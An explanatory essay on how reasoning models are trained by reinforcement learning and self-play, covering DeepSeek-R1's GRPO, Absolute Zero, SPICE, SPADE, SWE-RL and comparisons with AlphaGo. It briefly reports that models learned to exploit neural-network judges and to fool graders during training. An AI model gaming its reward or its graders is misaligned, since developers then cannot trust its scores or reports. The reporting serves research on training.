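The set contains no mathematical proofs, because proofs were too hard to check automatically. The list may not match R1-Zero's own training set exactly. Guo and colleagues report 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 problems.

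Each step works like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of the 32 problems.
2. Fixed rules give each solution a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward, with equal weight, encourages the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. The program compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem.
4. Training makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

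This procedure does not score the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues also avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of 64 answers to each question, it reached 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

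These scores probably reflect real skill. The training problems came from contests held before 2023, and DeepSeek removed passages from the training text that matched test questions word for word, though this filter would not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 high-school olympiad, held after DeepSeek finished collecting the base model's text.

The solutions grew much longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one solution, the model squares both sides of an equation, continues for a while, then stops and starts over. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

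The training did not directly reward any of these habits, but the base model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its web text included many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought that, given other laboratories' replications, such copying was not needed to explain R1's reasoning. A separate dispute is whether the training created new ability or brought out what the base model already had.

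R1-Zero took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, at a cost of roughly $200,000. Training the base model had cost about $6 million.

### One update by hand

DeepSeek calls its update rule group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each solution in a group gets a number called its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Ignoring the reward for format, each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero. Training changes the parameters in proportion to A ∇ log p(y|x), averaged over the eight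 attempts, where A is the advantage of attempt y at problem x.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the model. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common when a problem is very hard or very easy for the model. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups, and one with a 99% success rate will pass all 16 just as often.

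The group-relative rule is close to filtering. With large groups, its average update on a problem is ∇p(C) / √(p(C)(1 − p(C))), where p(C) is the model's success rate. Filtering, which trains only on the correct solutions, gives ∇ log p(C), which equals ∇p(C) / p(C). Both raise the success rate, but they weight problems differently. On a problem that the model already solves 99% of the time, the group-relative update is about ten times as strong, because it acts on the few failures that filtering discards.

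It is even closer to REINFORCE, the method DeepMind used for self-play in 2016, except that it uses the advantage instead of the game's result and words instead of moves. If a correct solution contains an error that the model later corrects, training reinforces both the error and the correction. As in Go, such mistakes should average out over many attempts.

The main component GRPO lacks is a value function. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the chance of success from an unfinished solution. Guo and colleagues left out this network partly because it is usually about as large as the model being trained. They also argue that the estimate is hard to learn, because a model may contradict earlier steps later in a long chain of thought. In their tests on mathematics, PPO came close to GRPO's performance, but only after careful tuning.

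The full rule also limits how far the model can move at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 solutions at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the later batches the network was no longer quite the one that had written them. Write w for the new probability of a solution divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) holds w between the two limits. A correct solution thus stops gaining once w passes 1 + ε. A further small penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over the whole run R1-Zero could move a long way from where it started.

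### From one model's solutions to the next model

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and had learned little about writing or general conversation. DeepSeek therefore used R1-Zero's solutions to help train a second model, R1, in four stages.

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems. DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, removing repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then trained on them, which produced a model called Dev1.
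2. Dev1 went through reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The result was Dev2.
3. Dev2 wrote several solutions to each problem in a larger set. DeepSeek kept only correct ones and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This left about 600,000 solutions, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and other tasks. A fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on all 800,000 and became Dev3.
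4. Dev3 went through a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The result was R1.

Like STaR and ReST-EM, this procedure discards the trained network and keeps its solutions. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that restarting made little difference on the programming problems they trained on, but gave much better results on a different set. Restarting also lets developers correct unwanted patterns, since they can edit a written solution much more easily than a network's parameters.

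| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), win rate | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The model became much worse at mathematics in the first stage, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of rewritten solutions. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost skill. Dev3 then did about as well as Dev2 or slightly better on these mathematics tests, although it had only imitated Dev2's solutions. It could match Dev2 because the filter had removed Dev2's mistakes.

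Over the whole process, R1 gained much more in programming and general usefulness than in mathematics. It finished two points above R1-Zero on AIME and nine points below it on the Chinese olympiad. Creating the training examples by reusing solutions this way took only about 5,000 processor-hours, compared with 101,000 to train R1-Zero.

R1's training was only partly self-training. People set the style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote solutions. For some problems in the third stage, DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether an answer matched the known one. DeepSeek later distilled R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training them on the same 800,000 examples.

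### What laboratories have disclosed since

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a newer model, built for agents in the physical world, whose training closely follows R1's pattern of reusing solutions. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes four solutions to each question. Another language model filters out reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or poorly connected to the image, and the developers favour questions on which the solutions agree. They then train a fresh model on the results, starting from the pretraining checkpoint, and put it through a second stage of reinforcement learning.

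According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, first on good examples and then with GRPO. It merges the experts into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own text and learns to bring its probabilities closer to the experts'. The new model gets guidance on every word, whereas GRPO gives it one number for a whole solution. In this respect, the merging stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training more than R1-Zero's training does, though the guidance comes from other trained networks instead of a search.

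Filtering still matters for current models. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that when GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, trained on its own attempts at long tasks, its average score fell to 0.205 with unfiltered attempts and rose to 0.421 with filtered ones. By the first section's calculation, training on a model's unaltered output should leave its score unchanged on average, so the large fall suggests that these attempts differed from what the model would normally write.

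Even the more open companies withhold a lot. Scientific American noted that DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data with its *Nature* paper. Still, Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* said AI companies rarely submit their models to outside reviewers.

For the leading American models, much of the public evidence about training comes from outside analysts. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), had to estimate how much computation OpenAI used, and concluded that the company had focused on further training of a smaller model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that the major capability gains now come from using more computation for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis credits reinforcement learning with much of the programming ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,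 that performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time gives roughly the same gain.

These estimates indicate how much reinforcement learning the companies do, but not whether a particular model also trained on its predecessor's solutions, how many it used, or how the company cleaned them.

Epoch AI interviewed people about the tasks that laboratories now use for training, and found that the tasks have spread from mathematics and programming to office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees worried most that models find ways to fool the graders, and said that preventing this takes many rounds of revision. So people still do a great deal of work for this kind of training, but they now write problems and verifiers instead of solutions.

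### The loop beside AlphaGo Zero's

Some researchers call this kind of training self-play. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, for example, calls its method "Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play". In this method, a model explores solutions and a verifier checks the outcomes. No copy of the model sets a challenge for another, so the method is self-training in the sense used here.

The group average partly serves as an opponent. An attempt earns a positive advantage only if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same problem, so the standard rises as the model improves. But unlike an opponent in Go, the average doesn't create new and harder challenges for the model.

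DeepSeek also tried tree search, another part of AlphaGo's method. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the first version of DeepSeek's report listed it as one of two early approaches that failed.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| Source of tasks | New positions from its own games | Problems collected by people, with some generated by programs |
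| Verifier | The rules of Go | Known answers and program tests |
| Learning target | For each position, the move probabilities found by search and the result of the game | For each whole solution, a push up or down according to its advantage |
| Value function | Yes, in the same network as the policy | None |
| Opponent | Itself | None, though its other attempts at the problem set the standard |

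## How models train on problems they set themselves

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from a fixed collection of problems. Several research groups have since trained models to write the problems too, usually by giving one network different instructions for writing and solving. This is closer to AlphaGo Zero's self-play. But every finished game of Go has a valid result, whereas a language model can easily write a problem that is trivial, impossible or paired with a wrong answer. So the problems need checking as well as the solutions.

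### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds every problem from a short Python program. The model writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output, so nobody has to supply an answer. There are three types of task, in which the model must work out a hidden output, input or program.

One program from their examples sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, and adds up the results. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. It could serve for all three tasks:

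| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [4, 3, 2, 1] | The output, 20 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | An input that gives 20 | Runs the program on the solver's input |
| Induction | Five inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the solver's program on inputs it has not seen |

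In abduction, any input that works is correct. Here [1, 2, 3, 4] would pass, and so would the one-number list [20].

Each training step works like this:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier examples and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a description.
2. Python runs each program twice. The system discards programs that crash, return nothing, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on the two runs.
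3. The solver attempts each problem eight times, which gives an estimate of its success rate.
4. The proposer's reward is one minus that success rate, or zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. An invalid problem costs it a point.
5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.
6. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, then updates the shared network.

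Zhao and colleagues applied this to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the resulting models with ones that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. The last column averages the programming and mathematics scores.

| Training | Starting model | Curated problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
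| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

The best Absolute Zero model beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points on average, but the two started from different models. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. It also scored lower in mathematics than most of the models trained on mathematics problems. So the problems the model set itself were roughly as good as curated ones, which is surprising given that nobody had to collect them.

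The gains in mathematics are more striking because all the training problems were Python puzzles. The Coder version improved by 15.2 points and the plain version by 10.9, while models trained on curated programming problems gained an average of only 0.65.

Larger models also benefited more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated mathematics problems. It also sometimes wrote alarming chains of thought.

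### How hard the problems should be

As in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the solver learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail. When only some succeed, a short calculation shows how much it can learn.

Write p for the solver's success rate on a problem. Let g₊ be the average direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make a correct attempt more likely, and g₋ the same for a wrong attempt. The first section showed that these directions cancel over all attempts, so

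p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0.

It also showed that the direction that raises the success rate is ∇p = p g₊. Combining the two gives

∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

The solver therefore learns from the difference between its correct and wrong attempts, and p(1 − p) sets how strongly. This factor is largest when the solver succeeds half the time. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and several later methods base the proposer's reward on it. Absolute Zero's reward favours harder problems:

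| Solver's true success rate | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − p | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure | 66% | 99% | 66% |
| Absolute Zero's average reward when eight attempts are used to estimate p | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

By the calculation above, the solver learns about as much from a problem it solves one time in eight as from one it solves seven times in eight. Absolute Zero rewards the proposer seven times as much for the harder problem. One argument for this is that a hard problem stays useful longer as the solver improves.

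In practice the preference is weaker than it looks from the formula. If the solver's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, it fails all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. For a true success rate p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%.

Zhao and colleagues also found a limit to making problems harder. The proposer often left comments in its programs explaining what the code did, and performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed these comments. They suggest that the comments had given the solver hints it needed to solve some of the problems.

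### Documents and games

Python can check only problems about programs. To cover other subjects, *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it. The solver must answer without seeing the passage.

For example, one passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which is in the passage. Later, it used the same passage to generate a problem about how far a planet must be from its star if its moon causes perfect eclipses. The solver has to work this out from the ratio of size to distance, but the answer is still a number in the passage.

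The questions got harder during training. When Liu, Jin and colleagues tested an early version of the solver on questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. Later solvers raised the success rate on an early proposer's questions from 55% to 85%.

The proposer's reward in SPICE is based on p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, and is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Replacing it with Absolute Zero's reward, which favors low success rates, lowered the average score from 50.6 to 48.2 in mathematics and from 35.0 to 30.8 in general reasoning. This may be partly because SPICE takes its answers from documents. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answers, so even a problem that the solver rarely gets right has a correct answer. In SPICE, the model extracts the answer from a passage, and the automatic check covers only the format. A low success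 rate can therefore mean that the question is ambiguous or its answer is wrong, and rewarding low success rates encourages such questions.

SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 35.8 to 44.9 over eleven tests. Absolute Zero reached 40.7, and *R-Zero*, which uses the model's own majority vote as the answer key, reached 39.5. But when Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran SPICE and R-Zero on the same model for *WIST*, SPICE scored 41.8 and R-Zero 40.6. That cuts SPICE's advantage over R-Zero from 5.4 points to 1.2, so its use of documents probably helps less than the first results suggested. Li and colleagues' own method, which retrieves web pages during training, reached 43.1.

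Competitive games provide a stricter check. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by self-play on turn-based text games that are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The rules decide who wins, so the method needs no answer key. It also needs no separate reward for difficulty, because the model plays against a copy of itself, which is always a well-matched opponent. This makes it the closest of these methods to AlphaGo Zero. Liu, Jin and colleagues credit it with showing that such games can teach reasoning that transfers to other tasks, but they point out that people have to design the games carefully.

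### Environments the model writes itself

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had the model write the games too. Each game is a Python program, called an environment, with two functions. The first sets up the starting position, and the second takes the player's action and returns what happens next and any reward. In the simplest example, the program picks a hidden five-letter word, allows six guesses, shows after each guess which letters are right, and gives a reward of 1 for finding the word.

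The proposer also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward is the solver's success rate with the hint minus the success rate without it. If the solver wins 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the proposer earns 0.6. The proposer earns nothing for an impossible game, where the solver scores 0 either way, or for a trivial one, where it scores 1 either way. Comparing results with and without the hint often distinguishes a very hard game from a broken one, which a success rate alone cannot do.

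On a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points more than the best method with fixed environments across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. In a separate setting where the model learned to use software tools, scores rose by 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the proposer worked best when it had access to documents and a memory of its earlier environments.

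SPADE gives the model more control over the verifier than Absolute Zero does. Python still runs the code as written, but the model writes the rule for what counts as success. The system discards environments that do not run, but the remaining ones may not reward anything worth learning.

### Planting and repairing software bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues had the same model plant bugs in real software projects and repair them. The projects' existing tests can check the work.

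1. The proposer explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that something breaks. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
2. Automatic checks confirm that enough tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken code. They also restore the changed files one at a time, to make sure that each change contributes to the bug.
3. The solver gets the broken project and the tests that the proposer removed, which serve as a description of what the code should do.
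4. The system puts the original test files back, so that the solver cannot pass by editing them, and runs the tests. The solver earns 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.
5. If the repair fails, the system adds the faulty repair to the project and sets the result as a new bug.

The proposer's reward resembles Absolute Zero's. It is 1 − 1.8s when the solver's success rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, −0.8 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and −1 when the bug fails the checks.

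Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter programming model made by Meta. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They trained another copy on the same projects using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated, and the self-play model stayed ahead of it throughout training. These gains are good evidence that the skill transfers, because the self-play bugs came only with tests, while the benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language.

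The difficulty reward mattered very little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for passing the automatic checks and ignored the solver's success rate, the model did almost as well. They suggest that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in Absolute Zero, the average score fell only slightly, from 46.8 to 45.4.

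A steady supply of new problems seems to matter more. When Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play, it did worse than a model that kept planting new bugs. Training a model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them.

### When the proposer runs out of ideas

A proposer can pass every check by writing the same few kinds of problem. Wei and colleagues saw this when they simply asked the model to introduce bugs. It tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these taught the solver little. They got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code, and the best results by also having it undo changes from the project's history.

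Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to make programs harder over time. They required some new programs to use the result of an earlier one. The model often wrote a new program that returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which added no difficulty, and they dropped the idea.

A reward for difficulty doesn't stop the proposer from repeating itself, because a thousand versions of one puzzle can all have a success rate of one half. Absolute Zero relies partly on showing the proposer earlier examples and asking for something different. Without those examples, the average score fell by 3.0 points, about twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer directly for variety, which made no significant difference.

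In March 2026, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offered a general explanation. They argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if each round of problems contains more learnable information than the last. To measure it, they use epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced. Given some data X, find the model P that minimises

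|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model's description and the second term is the average amount of information it fails to predict. Epiplexity is |P| for the best model, and it measures how much reusable structure the data contains. A thousand versions of one puzzle have little, because a short description covers them all. Random noise also has little, because no description helps to predict it. The result depends on the learner too, since a small network can't use a model that is too large or too slow for it.

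Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated epiplexity, a measure of learnable information, by measuring how much the learner's prediction error on each piece of data fell between the data's first use and the end of training. They then ran self-play in the style of Absolute Zero. The learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. Induction problems contained much more learnable information than the other two types.

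They recommend three remedies:

- Use the solver's progress to improve the proposer and the verifier, so that they keep up with it.
- Give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the problems become richer.
- Let it look for outside material suited to what it can currently learn.

The explanation fits the repetitive bugs that Wei and colleagues saw and would explain why documents help. But the experiments are small, and they don't show that more learnable information would have prevented the decline. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have tested the measure and that some learnable information may not help with the task. They also cite Absolute Zero as evidence that proposers drift towards trivial programs that return their input, although Zhao and colleagues describe only something similar, in a variant they abandoned. In the version they kept, the 7- and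 14-billion-parameter models were still improving at these tasks after 200 steps. Collapse is therefore a risk of this kind of training, but it doesn't always happen, at least over a few hundred steps.

### What "zero data" leaves in

The "zero" in Absolute Zero means that the model trains on no problems or answers from outside. People still supplied the following:

- The base model, which had learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Starting from the version specialised in programming raised the final average by 3.6 points.
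- Python itself, and a list of modules that programs may not use.
- The three types of task. Without induction, the average fell by 3.0 points.
- The instructions for each role, which ask for creative and challenging problems and compare the induction task to an IQ test.
- The rewards and other settings, which Zhao and colleagues chose after trying many alternatives.
- One starting example, a program that returns its input. They say that the model could have managed without it.

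The base model is by far the largest of these contributions. Adding more problems written by people made little difference. Zhao and colleagues tried starting the collection of examples with problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The model was better at programming at first but ended at about the same level as without them, and it was worse at mathematics.

Wei and colleagues question how far such a closed loop can go. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language but would not discover what is in real software projects, because the rules of Python do not determine it. Their own method therefore starts from existing projects, which already contain a good deal of human work, including the tests that check the repairs.

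### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the base model as well, starting two small networks from random parameters. The first, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The second, the learner, receives only the output of these programs and predicts each byte from the ones before it. They designed the language so that anything the generator writes is a valid program that runs and produces an output of limited length.

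They could not simply reward the generator for output that was hard to predict, because a program can always add random bytes. Instead, they compared two directions. One is the direction in which the learner's parameters would move to predict this output better. The other is the direction in which they have actually moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ)⟩|,

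where L is the learner's error on output y, θ is its current parameters, θ_half is its parameters halfway through the rounds so far, and P rescales each parameter according to the optimiser's step sizes. The angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. Output that the learner can already predict gives almost no gradient, while random bytes give a gradient unrelated to its past progress, so both should earn little.

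The generator soon found programs with recognisable mathematical patterns. By round 512 it had written one that printed the Fibonacci sequence, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music and other data, none of which either network had trained on. The learner's predictions improved steadily with more self-play, at rates comparable to those of models trained directly on such data. A learner trained on randomly sampled programs improved much more slowly.

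Self-play worked better for images, music and speech than training on artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language, but worse for text and code. The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples, such as adding numbers and reversing strings, which it did almost perfectly after seeing enough examples.

Cowsik and colleagues also measured epiplexity. They trained new learners on programs from successive stages of the generator's training and found that both learnable information and performance on real data grew steadily. This differs from the sharp fluctuations that Liu, Qi and colleagues saw, and suggests that a well-chosen reward can keep learnable information rising, at least in small networks.

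All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest Absolute Zero model. Some human data influenced the training indirectly, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the learner's predictions on web text and DNA.

The learner cannot discover facts about the world, such as the capital of France or the meaning of a word, through computation alone. It can predict patterns in text without knowing what the text is about. The experiment shows that a network can learn some generally useful patterns from self-play alone, but it did not produce a reasoning model. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the method might work alongside ordinary pretraining, and do not see it as a replacement for human data.

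## Three views of the comparison with AlphaGo

Observers disagree about how much we can learn about reasoning models from AlphaGo's history. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the writer Benjamin Todd argue that reasoning models are already developing as AlphaGo did. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AlphaGo's method was right but that developers of language models gave up much of it by starting from human text. Others think the method worked because Go has exact rules, a clear winner and an evenly matched opponent always available, which few other tasks have.

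### Gwern: each model trains the next

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and a successor called o3 that December. Most commentators were interested in how o1's answers improved when it wrote a longer chain of thought. In January 2025, Gwern argued that they were missing much of the point of such a model, which was to produce training data for the next one. The loop he described has four steps:

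1. o1 works on a hard problem, goes down many dead ends, and eventually reaches the right answer.
2. The company cuts out the dead ends and keeps a clean solution.
3. The next model trains on that solution and learns to reach such answers more directly.
4. That model can then solve harder problems, which provide the data for its own successor.

AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its search found better moves than its network would have played, and the network learned to play them without searching.

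Gwern also explained why a company would not just let o1 think for longer. He uses "search" loosely, for any extra computation spent on one problem, including longer reasoning and more attempts. More search raises a model's score immediately, he says, but the gains soon flatten. Computers have long been able to examine far more chess positions than a grandmaster, and if that were enough, they would have mastered chess in the 1960s. The hard part is choosing which positions to examine, which requires a better model.

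A company may therefore have little reason to release its best model. If the model costs a thousand times too much to serve to customers, the company can use it to train a successor, then distil the result into a cheaper model. Outsiders would see only the small models, much as Go players never got to study AlphaZero a third of the way through its training. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, an expensive version of o1. He also believed that Anthropic had kept a large model private and used it to train a smaller one, though he gave no evidence.

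He was partly trying to work out why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic, and he did not think the company had built human-level AI or was about to. He warned that this kind of training might produce only a one-off gain, with a sudden rise in test scores before progress returned to its usual pace. Improvement in subjects far from the training problems would persuade him otherwise.

The evidence since then supports him more on the first point than the second. Companies have kept expanding reinforcement learning, and Kourabi and Patel credit it with the major recent gains in capability, so it was probably not a one-off. But many of the best-documented gains are in programming, where tests can check the work. DeepSeek's account of R1 also supports only part of the loop. Training a fresh model on its predecessor's filtered solutions passed on the predecessor's skill at mathematics but added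 little to it.

### What Jones measured in Hex

Gwern relies on an experiment from well before reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero players on Hex boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. Their neural networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them on the Elo scale by having them play each other, with perfect play set at zero.

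On every board size, each player improved for a while and then levelled off. The best rating achievable with a given amount of computation kept rising until the players reached perfect play, because larger networks kept improving after smaller ones had stopped. During this rise, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three.

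Jones then varied the search, letting players trained on the largest board examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. More search helped each player a lot at first, then less and less. To reach a given rating, a player with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search. By this rule, if one player has to examine 450 positions per move to reach some rating, a player with ten times its training needs 30, and one with a hundred times its training needs 2.

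This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. His suggested explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

The rule also says when each is worth paying for. Write T for the cost of training and S for the cost of search per move. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the search needed for a given rating is proportional to T^(−1.18). Over M moves, the total cost is

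T + MS,

and setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives T = 1.18 MS. The cheapest way to reach a given level is therefore to spend slightly more on training than on all the search the player will ever do. If the player has only a few moves to make, most of the work should go into search. If millions of people will use it, the company should train it much more and let it search less. This supports Gwern's view that a company gains more by building the results of expensive search into the next model than by selling the search.

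The result may not carry over as neatly to other tasks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between computation and strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. But Jones says such smooth progress might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

OpenAI built o1 from an earlier language model, GPT-4o. Gwern compares the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 with AlphaGo's rating curve, which kept rising. Continued improvement describes the sequence of AlphaGo programs better than it describes any single training run. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with very little improvement. It suggests that larger networks might have become stronger in the same training time, if the pattern from the smaller games it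 studied also holds in Go. This fits Gwern's claim that lasting progress needs better models. However, all these games have exact rules, so none of the experiments show what happens when results can't be judged reliably.

### Todd's flywheel

Todd made a similar case to a general audience in early 2025. A company could ask o1 to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The better model would solve harder problems, supplying more solutions for the next round of training. He calls this a potential flywheel. He argues that it avoids model collapse because the company keeps only solutions that pass a check. He also argues that these solutions are better training material than most web text because they are correct and include all the reasoning.

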